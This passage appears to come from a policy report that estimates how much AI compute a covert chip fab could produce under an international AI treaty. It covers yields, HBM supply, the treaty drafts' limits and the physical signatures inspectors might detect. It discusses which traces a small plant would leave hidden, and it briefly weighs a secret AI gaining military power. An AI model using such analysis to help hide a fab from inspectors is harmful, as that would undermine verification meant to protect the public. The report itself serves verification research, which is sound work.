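The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the 1,000 wspm plant. The base case has a yield of 30 percent, which corresponds to 0.18 defects/cm².

| Change | H100e a year after packaging |
|---|---|
| Base case | 69,000 |
| 0.1 defects/cm² (51% die yield) | 118,000 |
| 0.3 defects/cm² (14% die yield) | 31,000 |
| Performance as specified (0.38 H100e per die) | 88,000 |
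| 60% packaging yield | 52,000 |
| 95% packaging yield | 82,000 |
| Ascend 950 design, performance as specified | 168,000 |

Defect density affects output more than any other manufacturing input. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 defects per cm² raises output almost fourfold, while plausible changes in packaging or measured speed change output by less than a factor of two. An inspector who knew a plant's exact size but not its yield could therefore estimate its output only roughly.

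The plant's output also depends on the chip's design. The Ascend 950 uses two smaller dies in place of the 910C's large ones, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI. At the same defect density, 48 percent of 400 mm² dies work, compared with 30 percent of the larger dies, and less of the wafer's edge is wasted. On paper, a 950 has about half an H100's computing power. The plant could make about 333,000 of them a year, which by the same measure would provide nearly twice as much total computing power as making 910Cs. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes combining small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields.

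That gain may be smaller than it looks, because the 950 uses SMIC's newer process, whose extra patterning steps could cause more defects. But even at 0.26 defects/cm², the plant would make 122,000 H100e a year with the 950 design. A small plant with a poor process would do better to avoid very large dies, so inspectors shouldn't dismiss a line just because it couldn't make a die as large as the H100's.

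These figures don't measure how well the chips work together. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia without completing a training run. Huawei's software was a large part of the problem, and a secret project might use that same software or have to write its own.

### Memory is a separate industry

HBM needs its own kind of fab because of how it stores data. It is made of DRAM chips, in which each cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor and has one transistor to control access. A DRAM process has to form billions of tall, narrow capacitors, along with transistors that leak very little charge, whereas a processor needs fast transistors and many layers of wiring. The two processes use many of the same kinds of machine, but engineers have to develop them separately.

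China's largest memory maker, CXMT, gives an idea of how long that takes. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces the company's origins to 2016. CXMT licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and reportedly obtained 2.8 terabytes of its technical documents. It also hired experienced engineers from abroad. CXMT lost money every year until 2025, and although it now makes ordinary DRAM in huge volumes, it still struggles with HBM.

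HBM requires another stage of manufacturing after the memory wafer is complete. Machines etch deep holes through the silicon and fill them with copper to carry signals from one layer to the next. Others grind the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hair, and cut it into dies. The maker then stacks eight or more dies on a base die that connects them to the processor. It has to test the dies before stacking and the stack afterwards, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Wang and colleagues list cracking, warping, heat stress and faulty bonds among the problems, and even the leading makers have trouble with taller stacks.

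Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3 at about 35 percent for the memory dies and 70 percent for stacking, or roughly 25 percent overall. If every layer is equally likely to fail, that stacking yield implies a success rate of about 96 percent per layer, and a twelve-layer stack would succeed only 59 percent of the time. Citing anonymous sources, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* gives a similar yield of 20 to 30 percent for CXMT's newer HBM3E, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader.

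If a memory die covers about 110 mm², a wafer holds 579 of them. At CXMT's modelled yields, 203 of those dies work, enough for 25 stacks, of which about 18 work. The memory plant would then need 65,000 wafers a year, or about 5,400 wspm, to make the 1.15 million stacks for the 1,000 wspm processor plant. Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese HBM in 2026 imply roughly 13 to 16 stacks per wafer, so the memory plant might have to be even larger.

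Packaging needs a third line to make interposers, the finely wired bases that sit under the processor dies and memory. An interposer is usually a slice of silicon without transistors. One that holds two 665 mm² dies and eight stacks would cover perhaps 2,500 mm², so about 15 would fit on a wafer. The 1,000 wspm plant would use about 800 wspm of interposers. Interposer wafers are much simpler than processor wafers and an old fab could make them, but they still need lithography, etching and metal deposition.

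### The Ascend shortage

Huawei's recent production is a good test of whether memory limits output, because SMIC can make far more processor dies than Huawei can pair with HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, and that it could easily have made more with enough memory. China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Samsung delivered seven million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing export controls on HBM and enforcing them.

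SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make only about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. It thought Huawei could have made more than five million with unlimited memory. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That looks like either a mix-up with the 2026 forecast or a different estimate.

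Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Only 240,000 of the Ascend chips use Chinese HBM, while about 510,000 rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks. The other 750,000 are the Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM. Patel and colleagues were therefore about right on what Chinese HBM could support, but Huawei's total didn't fall as they predicted because Huawei found other memory.

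These two analyses aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI takes its figure for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, which openly campaigns for tighter export controls. Prices are better evidence. Reuters found that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose, and that HBM bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the usual price. The Ascend 950DT and 950PR have the same processor dies, but the 950DT has faster memory. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), relaying Reuters, puts the 950DT above 250,000 yuan and the 950PR at just over 80,000. That threefold difference is hard to explain unless fast memory is very scarce.

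Huawei says it has its own HBM, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that nobody has named the company that makes it and that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Outsiders don't know where a major accelerator's memory comes from, even though analysts study the industry closely.

The HBM shortage may not last. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from about 30,000 wafer starts per month (wspm) at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. A secret processor plant running at 1,000 wspm would need about a twentieth of the 2028 capacity, or less with better yields. If inspectors could account for only 95 percent of the output of declared memory plants, the other 5 percent might be enough to supply the secret plant.

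### Doing without new HBM

Using stockpiled HBM wouldn't reduce performance at first. The foreign stockpile of 13 million stacks would have supplied the 1,000 wspm plant for eleven years, though Huawei has already used most of it. But old stacks may not fit new designs. Epoch AI notes that the 950DT needs larger and faster stacks than the 16 GB ones in the stockpile, so Huawei has kept using those in the older 910C. An inventory of memory at the start of an agreement would have to include stacks already attached to chips, because buyers have reportedly removed HBM from imported modules and reused it.

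Ordinary memory is slower. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and can read 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C and 40 percent of the rate of the 950DT. Epoch AI infers from a photograph and the specifications that this memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, but it might be a custom design. Either way, the speed is plausible for ordinary memory, since one of Nvidia's workstation cards matches it with GDDR7, a type made for graphics cards.

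How much this matters depends on the work. A chip needs at least

time = the larger of (operations ÷ computing speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory speed)

When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token (a word or part of a word). If a chip holds 100 GB of parameters, the 950PR can read them at most 16 times a second and the 950DT at most 40 times. When the model reads a long prompt, the chip processes many tokens each time it loads a parameter, so slow memory slows the work much less. The same is true of most of the work of training a model on existing text.

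Patel and colleagues seem too pessimistic about chips like the 950PR. They judged ordinary memory unsuitable for leading language models, both for serving many users and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from large numbers of its own answers. An H100 can do about 600 8-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory. The 950PR, with half the computing speed and half the memory speed, can do about 625, so it would run short of data at about the same point as an H100. Developers have trained many leading models on H100s. A project would need at least twice as many 950PRs as H100s, with extra links between them, but the chips wouldn't sit idle most of the time.

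A more radical design keeps all the data in memory on the processor die. The first processor from Groq, an American company, has 230 megabytes of SRAM on a 725 mm² die and no external memory chips, so it needs neither HBM nor an interposer. The SRAM is extremely fast, at about 80 terabytes a second. The chip is made on a 14 nm process, so a plant could produce it without a 7 nm-class line.

These chips are limited by their memory capacity. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 GB. It would fit on a single 910C but would need more than 300 of these chips. Training usually takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the system also stores corrections and running averages for each one, so it would need almost 5,000 chips, not counting the memory for intermediate results.

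At the base-case defect density, a 1,000 wspm plant could make about 230,000 Groq-sized dies a year, with about 53 terabytes of memory in total. A year's output of the 910C would have 14,700 terabytes. On the treaty draft's 16-bit measure, each Groq chip counts as 0.19 H100e, so the year's output would be 44,000 H100e. That isn't far below the 910C plant's 69,000, even though the Groq chips would be much less useful for training large models. An agreement that counted only H100e would not account for this difference.

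### How much larger the plant becomes

A state that had to make all its own HBM would need a much larger operation than the processor fab alone. The table gives the extra wafer starts for each size of processor plant, assuming 910C-type accelerators.

| Processor wspm | Memory wspm at CXMT's modelled yield | Memory wspm at SK Hynix's reported yield | Interposer wspm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 540 | 190 | 80 |
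| 1,000 | 5,400 | 1,900 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 27,000 | 9,500 | 4,000 |

Total wafer starts are about seven times those of the processor plant at CXMT's yield, and still nearly four times at SK Hynix's. The 5,000 wspm plant would need almost as much memory capacity as SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote to HBM at the end of 2026.

The number of machines wouldn't necessarily rise as fast. Making memory takes most of the same kinds of tool as making processors, plus tools for etching and filling deep holes, thinning and cutting wafers, bonding dies and checking the bonds. At 1,000 wspm of processors, the memory plant would be too big for a single set of tools. If a memory wafer takes about as much scanner time as a 28 nm one, the plant's 5,400 wspm would need between two and seven immersion scanners. At 100 wspm of processors, the total for processors, memory and interposers is only 720 wspm, which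 one scanner might handle. A single line could then in principle make all three, but materials from one process could contaminate another, and the engineers would have to develop both the processor and memory processes on the same few machines.

If HBM came from a stockpile or a declared plant, the secret factory would need to add only packaging. The 1,000 wspm plant would assemble about 144,000 packages a year, or 400 a day, and one or two of each packaging machine would probably be enough. China also has a large commercial packaging industry, and Epoch AI notes that US export controls omit many bonding and stacking tools. Packaging is therefore a much smaller obstacle than memory, at least for China.

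Ordinary memory would have a similar effect on the plant's size. At 128 GB per package, the 1,000 wspm plant would use about 18 million GB a year, the amount in 1.5 million phones with 12 GB each. That is a tiny share of the phone market, so inspectors couldn't rely on purchases of ordinary memory to reveal a plant. Strict control of HBM would still be worthwhile, because it would force the builders to either run a plant several times larger or accept slower memory.

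## How much secret output would matter

The output floor, the smallest production that would make a difference, depends on how much the agreement lets everyone else build. If declared data centres keep growing, even a fairly large secret plant adds little to the world's computing power, but the same plant would matter much more if it were the only one still making AI chips. The floor also depends on what counts as a difference, because breaking an agreement's rules takes far fewer chips than catching up with a leading AI company.

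### What the drafts forbid

Most drafts limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, used to train a model. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. For models that existed before the agreement, they would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster with more than 16 H100e of computing power or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory would have to be in a monitored facility. Eleven of Huawei's 910C accelerators would exceed the memory limit with only about 9 H100e of computing power.

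Other drafts are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Draft | Banned training run | Monitored or licensed run | Banned cluster | Monitored or licensed cluster |
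|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | — | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | — | — | — |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100e) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100e) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100e) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100e) |

The conversions to H100e assume 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers they would be half as large.

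Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On the same assumption, 32 H100e could complete a run large enough to be banned under their draft within a year, while a run large enough to be banned under Miotti's or Aguirre's draft would need 32,000 H100e to finish in that time. The smallest secret output that would matter can therefore differ a thousandfold between drafts. A plant that made 9,000 H100e a year would produce 32 in two days and 32,000 in about three and a half years.

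A training run that exceeds the strictest limit won't necessarily produce a dangerous AI. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the leading edge in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### A year's output in context

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in January 2026, was 15 million. The newer figure seems to be for the end of 2025, so the stock in October 2026 is probably much larger. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which would mean the world added about 13 million H100e that year, or 36,000 a day.

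Chip smuggling is a smaller point of comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025 despite US export controls, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, a third of China's total, and comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. One started from indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate channels, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Their closeness is reassuring, although some of the same chips appear in the evidence for both. The first method depends heavily on two cases, which make up about 252,000 of the 282,000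 H100e in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. It also depends on a guess that about a quarter of diversion has been detected.

The table compares these figures with a year's output from the plants of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 wspm, before packaging losses of about a fifth. Training times assume that a whole year's chips work together at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| Yardstick | 9,000 H100e a year | 86,000 H100e a year | 430,000 H100e a year |
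|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' limit for unmonitored clusters, 2025 (16 H100e) | 560 times | 5,400 times | 27,000 times |
| Their limit for further training of existing models, 2025 (10^23 FLOP) | 3 hours | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Their limit for new training, 2025 (10^24 FLOP) | 31 hours | 3 hours | 39 minutes |
| Miotti's and Aguirre's limit for new training, 2025 (10^27 FLOP) | 3.6 years | 4.5 months | 27 days |
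| World AI compute, around the end of 2025 (20 million H100e) | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025, median (660,000 H100e) | 1.4% | 13% | 65% |
| The same, across the 90% interval | 0.6–3% | 5–30% | 27–148% |

The smallest plant could break every limit in Scher and colleagues' draft within its first year. Its chips could also run existing models on a large scale or adapt them for new tasks. But the plant would hardly change the balance of computing power between states, since the world added as much every six hours in 2025. The plant would take about 70 years to match the median estimate of smuggling.

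With 86,000 H100e a year, a state could support a serious research programme and, in theory, train very large models. The plant would still need almost eight years to match the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025. Its output would be significant compared with Chinese chip production, though estimates of that vary widely. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) implies that China could make about 250,000 H100e in 2026, while Epoch AI estimates 880,000 for Huawei alone. The secret plant would add about a third to the lower figure or about a tenth to the higher one.

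At 430,000 H100e a year, the plant could supply a developer of xAI's size in about a year and a half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, which the plant would need between two and six years to make. OpenAI may have had slightly more, and both companies are still expanding.

### Training a model and using one

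The training times in the table overstate what the smaller plants could do. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A year's worth of chips from the smallest plant would take 130 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and a year's worth from the middle plant would take two weeks. These times assume that the chips work well together for the whole run, but DeepSeek never managed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. The times could also double if the training needed 16-bit numbers.

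A leading developer needs computing power for experiments, failed runs and serving users, as well as for the final training run. 10^26 FLOP is also not a fixed standard for a leading model, since Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. A secret project that repeated Grok-3's training run at that point would be reproducing a two-year-old model.

Running an existing model is much easier. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, with some room to spare. The smallest plant's yearly output is equivalent to 560 such groups, and each group could answer many requests at once. A state could start with a model whose developer has published its parameters instead of training one from scratch.

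Improving a model is somewhere in between, because the computing power needed depends on how much the project wants to change. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using published models, so they try to prevent large changes by limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP. Any of the three plants could easily make enough chips to exceed that limit.

The date of the agreement therefore matters. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on training aren't enough if someone has already trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm or do much of the work of AI research. In that case, a small secret supply of chips could be dangerous even if it isn't used to train anything new. If no such model exists, the secret project has to develop one, and the larger figures for training and experiments become more relevant.

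### Growth, a freeze and a dismantled industry

The next table compares five years of secret output with the declared stock at the end of that period under different agreements. The declared stock starts at 20 million H100e, and the comparison ignores chip failures. In the growth case, declared compute rises by 50 percent a year, far more slowly than in 2025. The freeze stops all new production of AI chips but keeps existing ones. In the dismantled case, governments destroy nine-tenths of existing chips and close the factories. These cases are illustrative, and none of the drafts sets these exact terms.

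| Declared compute after five years | 9,000 H100e a year | 86,000 H100e a year | 430,000 H100e a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: 152 million H100e | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Freeze: 20 million H100e | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |
| Dismantled: 2 million H100e | 2% | 22% | 108% |

While declared production continues, diverting some of it may be easier than building a secret fab. One percent of the 13 million H100e added in 2025 would be 130,000, more than the middle plant makes in a year. An agreement would presumably make diversion harder than it has been under US export controls, but diversion would have to become much harder before a secret fab was the better source.

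The fallback in the *If Anyone Builds It* notes is a freeze, which removes that source but leaves the chips that inspectors failed to find at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the stock were 20 million H100e, the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a larger gap of around a million chips, based on Epoch AI's attempts to trace who owns existing chips.

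The smallest plant would take 33 years to make 300,000 H100e, so its output would barely add to a hoard of that size. The largest would take about eight months. A hoard is available immediately, but a fab can replace chips as they fail. If a plant makes *q* H100e a year and each chip lasts *L* years, its stock of working chips levels off at *q* × *L*. If chips last five years, the middle plant would never have more than 430,000 H100e working at once.

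AI chips may stay useful for more than five years. The Institute for Progress cites Nvidia executives who said in February 2026 that cloud companies had sold out of capacity on much of their six-year-old hardware. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, but under a freeze there would be no newer ones to buy.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an agreement closer to the growth case. In its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 but let monitored computing power grow. In a discussion of the scenario, a critic asked why the two governments wouldn't instead dismantle the supply chain by destroying fabs, EUV scanners and many existing chips, then breaking up the teams that know how to build them. The critic estimated that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Scher and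 colleagues similarly think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure.

One of the scenario's authors thought a world without a chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with secret projects. A project with 100,000 GPUs (the type of processor used in most AI systems) would give a state little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, but might give it a large one if there were no chip industry. By 2040, talks on restarting AI development could be stalled while the secret project was a few years from automating AI research. If each GPU is about as powerful as an H100, the middle plant would take 14 months to make 100,000 of them.

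The critic replied that governments willing to destroy their own EUV scanners would probably be too afraid of AI to run a secret project, and that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding one, after which other states would bomb it. The critic also argued that a secret AI would have fewer robots and data centres to take over than one would under Plan A, so any attempt to turn its intelligence into military power would involve visible construction. Finally, the critic said that GPUs probably last only about five years. That is a good argument against a hoard, but a much weaker one against a project with its own fab.

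The argument about relative advantage seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a secret fab. Once the industry was dismantled, the fab would also preserve skills that every other country had given up. If the agreement collapsed, the fab's owner could start expanding production while its rivals were still rebuilding. The 70 percent figure is just the critic's guess, and the prospect of bombing deters a state only if it expects to be caught.

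Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not only on their share of the world's total. If 86,000 H100e were enough to build an uncontrollable AI, that AI would be just as dangerous even if monitored data centres had a thousand times as many. Growth in declared compute protects much better against a rival gaining an advantage than against a dangerous AI that anyone with a small cluster could build.

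### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress makes this second danger worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 9,000 H100e could do work that would take about 2.2 million with today's algorithms. The Institute for Progress equates a little over two million Nvidia H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, with one developer of OpenAI's size. The smallest plant might then be large enough to matter under almost any agreement.

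Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could lower the minimum secret output that would matter before inspectors had time to adjust.

These agreements would also restrict algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would allow only approved methods in monitored training runs. They think verification is possible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Plan A uses regulation to make most improvement come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, and requires companies to publish their research so that they gain less from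 racing to find new methods.

That reply is convincing only if the restrictions work. The critic in the *AI 2040* discussion expected slow regulators and national rivalries to limit the slowdown to a factor of two. At half the usual rate, the computing power needed for a given capability would still fall about 16-fold in five years. A secret project could also ignore the restrictions and do its own research. The author who raised the 100,000-GPU case imagined such a project improving its algorithms 10- to 100-fold over about a decade.

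The secret project would have fewer chips for experiments, which should slow it down. One participant in the discussion estimated, without giving evidence, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or computing power. If that is roughly right, a project limited to 9,000 H100e a year would have trouble finding new methods by itself, though it could still use any that other people published.

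Another participant proposed a variant called "Plan A*", which would restrict computing power heavily and let algorithmic research continue. That participant thought it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. But it would also make a secret fab unusually valuable, because declared compute would be scarce and public research would keep making each secret chip more useful. Such an agreement would have to put more effort into finding small plants than one that also restricted algorithms.

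## What a plant reveals at each size

Cutting a plant's output shrinks some of its traces much more than others. A plant that starts 100 wafers a month buys a fiftieth as many blank wafers as one that starts 5,000, but it needs the same set of masks, about a third as many tools and nearly 40 percent of the staff. Each signature can be estimated as

signature = fixed part + rate × wspm

where the fixed part is what a plant needs before it can finish one wafer.

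Large fabs are the best source for consumption rates. TSMC and its subsidiaries could make more than 16 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers in 2024, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS G 00038 TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025). That is about 1.33 million wafer starts per month (wspm). Dividing the company's yearly consumption by this capacity gives its average consumption per wspm.

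Averages from a giant company don't show the fixed part, for which the number of tools is a better guide. A complete set has about 105 kinds of tool and a 20,000 wspm plant has about 1,000 tools, so a straight line between the two gives

tools ≈ 105 + 0.045 × wspm

or about 110, 150 and 330 tools at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 wspm. Vacuum pumps, heaters and air handling mostly run whether or not there is a wafer in the machine. For electricity and nitrogen, it is therefore reasonable to assume that consumption follows the number of tools. The fixed parts could easily be twice as large, since the research lines at Albany and Rapidus need 200 to 300 tools.

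### The building

Existing research lines use 17 to 43 m² of cleanroom per tool. At that density, a 1,000 wspm plant would need 2,600 to 6,500 m² of cleanroom. Lincoln Laboratory's building has nearly four times the floor area of its cleanroom. At the same ratio, the plant would have 10,000 to 26,000 m² of floor, as much as a mid-sized warehouse, though some of it would be offices.

A building of that size is easy to see in satellite images. The best commercial images have pixels 35 cm wide, according to NTI's *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, so a wall 100 metres long would cover nearly 300 of them. Recognising the building as a fab is harder, and depends largely on the equipment around it. A fab needs a substation, large chillers, exhaust scrubbers, gas tanks and its own water treatment. Auditors at TSMC's Hsinchu site toured a wastewater plant, a water purification system and a chemical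 warehouse.

An advanced packaging plant has much the same outbuildings as a wafer plant. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS 000412 TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) lists all three, along with a hazardous waste store, at a TSMC site that does only packaging. So an image of such a site would not show whether the plant made wafers or only packaged them.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using satellites to look for fabs under construction within a year of deciding to do so. They also warn that images may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, except perhaps by its cooling. The same is probably true of a small fab, which also needs a lot of cooling and has few windows. Satellite images in a *Financial Times* report showed how quickly three chip plants in Shenzhen had gone up, but according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images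 reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*, the link to Huawei came from people who knew about the project and from visits nearby.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors inside a plant use its floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper limit on its output. Counting the machines works at any size, but floor area works badly for a small plant, because a plant that starts 100 wafers a month needs almost the same cleanroom as one that starts 1,000.

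### Electricity

TSMC uses about 25 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 2.9 GW, or 2.1 kW for each wspm of capacity. At that rate, a 20,000 wspm plant would draw 43 MW, or 43 kW per tool, including each tool's share of air handling and cooling. The fixed part of the plant, 105 tools, would therefore draw about 4.5 MW, and each 1,000 wspm of capacity would add 1.9 MW. A 1,000 wspm plant would draw about 6.4 MW.

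That may be low for a 7 nm-class process, since TSMC's average includes many older and simpler chips. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power* measures energy efficiency in mask layers per kilowatt-hour. This accounts for the extra work in wafers with more layers, but it is still an average. Chao, in *TSMC's renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan's AI chip advantage at risk*, urges the company to track electricity separately for each process node. If each additional wafer takes twice the estimated energy, the 1,000 wspm plant would draw about 8 MW.

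Either figure is typical of a modest data centre. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider that too little to help much in finding a secret data centre. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. Like a data centre, a fab draws nearly constant power day and night, so even a good record of a site's electricity use might not show which of the two it is.

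*Verification methods for international AI agreements* acknowledges that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations. It cites the precedent of economists comparing China's reported growth with its energy use. That comparison works for a whole economy, but 6.4 MW is about 0.0006 percent of China's average electricity demand. Detecting a load that small would require measurements from a local substation, and someone would need a reason to look there.

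The plant's chips soon use more power than the plant. At 1.2 kW for each H100e, the chips the 1,000 wspm plant makes in a year need 83 MW, and those from its first month of full production need 6.9 MW. A year's output needs about 8 MW for the 100 wspm plant and about 415 MW for the 5,000 wspm plant. These figures would be higher if the chips were less efficient than the H100. Inspectors who monitor power use are therefore more likely to find the chips than the fab, although Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could spread its chips over many small sites.

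A fab that is mistaken for a data centre may still be discovered. Under an agreement that monitors data centres, an unexplained 6 MW load would give inspectors a reason to visit, and once inside they would almost certainly see that the etching tools weren't servers.

### Water, waste and gases

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water, which is water with nearly all salts, particles and bacteria removed. TSMC uses roughly 100 million m³ of water a year, or about 6 m³ for each wafer of capacity. A 1,000 wspm plant would use about 200 m³ a day if its water use scaled with the number of wafers, or about 620 m³ if it scaled with the number of tools. Actual use is probably in between, because purification systems keep water circulating even through idle pipes, but many tools use hardly any. A few hundred American households use a similar amount, as do many food and textile factories.

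The composition of the plant's waste is more distinctive than its volume. Its wastewater contains fluoride from etching and cleaning, copper from polishing and an alkaline chemical from developing the resist. Other industries produce some of these, but the combination suggests chipmaking. A sample from the sewer serving the plant could be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the plant runs a 7 nm or a 65 nm line, or whether the chemicals came from a declared plant upstream.

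Nitrogen keeps air and moisture away from wafers and tools. A very large fab can use about 50,000 m³ of it an hour. If such a fab starts 100,000 wafers a month with 5,000 tools, it uses 10 m³ an hour per tool. At that rate per tool, the 1,000 wspm plant would need 1,500 m³ an hour, or about 45 tonnes a day. Two road tankers of liquid nitrogen a day could supply this, as could a small plant that separates nitrogen from air. Steelworks, refineries and food processors have similar equipment, so it would show that a site is industrial but not that it is a fab.

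Fabs also use dozens of specialty gases in much smaller amounts. Silane supplies silicon for thin films, arsine and phosphine supply dopants, and fluorine compounds etch films and clean chambers. A 100 wspm plant might use only a few cylinders of some of these gases a year, much like a university laboratory or an LED maker. But it needs nearly all of them, and few other businesses do. A supplier who sells one customer the full range can therefore learn more from the variety of gases than an inspector can from the total tonnage.

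The fluorine compounds are also powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the air for a very long time. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) lists wide-area environmental monitoring among the most promising ways to verify nuclear disarmament without inspections, which raises the question of whether air sampling could also find a fab.

A small plant's gas emissions probably wouldn't reveal it from far away. TSMC's direct emissions are equivalent to around 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.125 tonnes per wafer of capacity. At that rate, a plant starting 1,000 wafers a month would emit the equivalent of 1,500 tonnes a year. If all of that were carbon tetrafluoride, which has about 7,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide by weight, it would be only 200 kg. The world emits more than 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrafluoride a year,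 much of it from aluminium smelters. Instruments downwind of a suspected site might still detect the gas. Fabs aren't getting much cleaner, since TSMC reports that its emissions per mask layer were 2 percent above the 2020 level, against a target of 10 percent below.

### Wafers and resist

A plant's use of blank wafers and resist is almost exactly proportional to its output. Excluding test wafers, the 1,000 wspm plant needs 12,000 wafers a year, or 0.075 percent of TSMC's capacity. The 100 wspm plant needs a tenth as many. If each wafer has 80 layers and each layer takes about 2 millilitres of resist, the 1,000 wspm plant uses about 160 litres a month.

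Those quantities could go unnoticed among a large supplier's ordinary sales. A new customer is easier to notice, especially one that orders resist for immersion scanners, which few companies make and only advanced fabs need. Resist also expires within months, so orders continue for as long as the plant runs.

Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the industry's raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. Their doubt seems justified for the wafers and gases used by a plant of 100 or 1,000 wspm. A plant of 5,000 wspm would buy wafers equal to about 0.4 percent of TSMC's capacity, which a careful audit of a few wafer makers might detect.

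### Tools, servicing and masks

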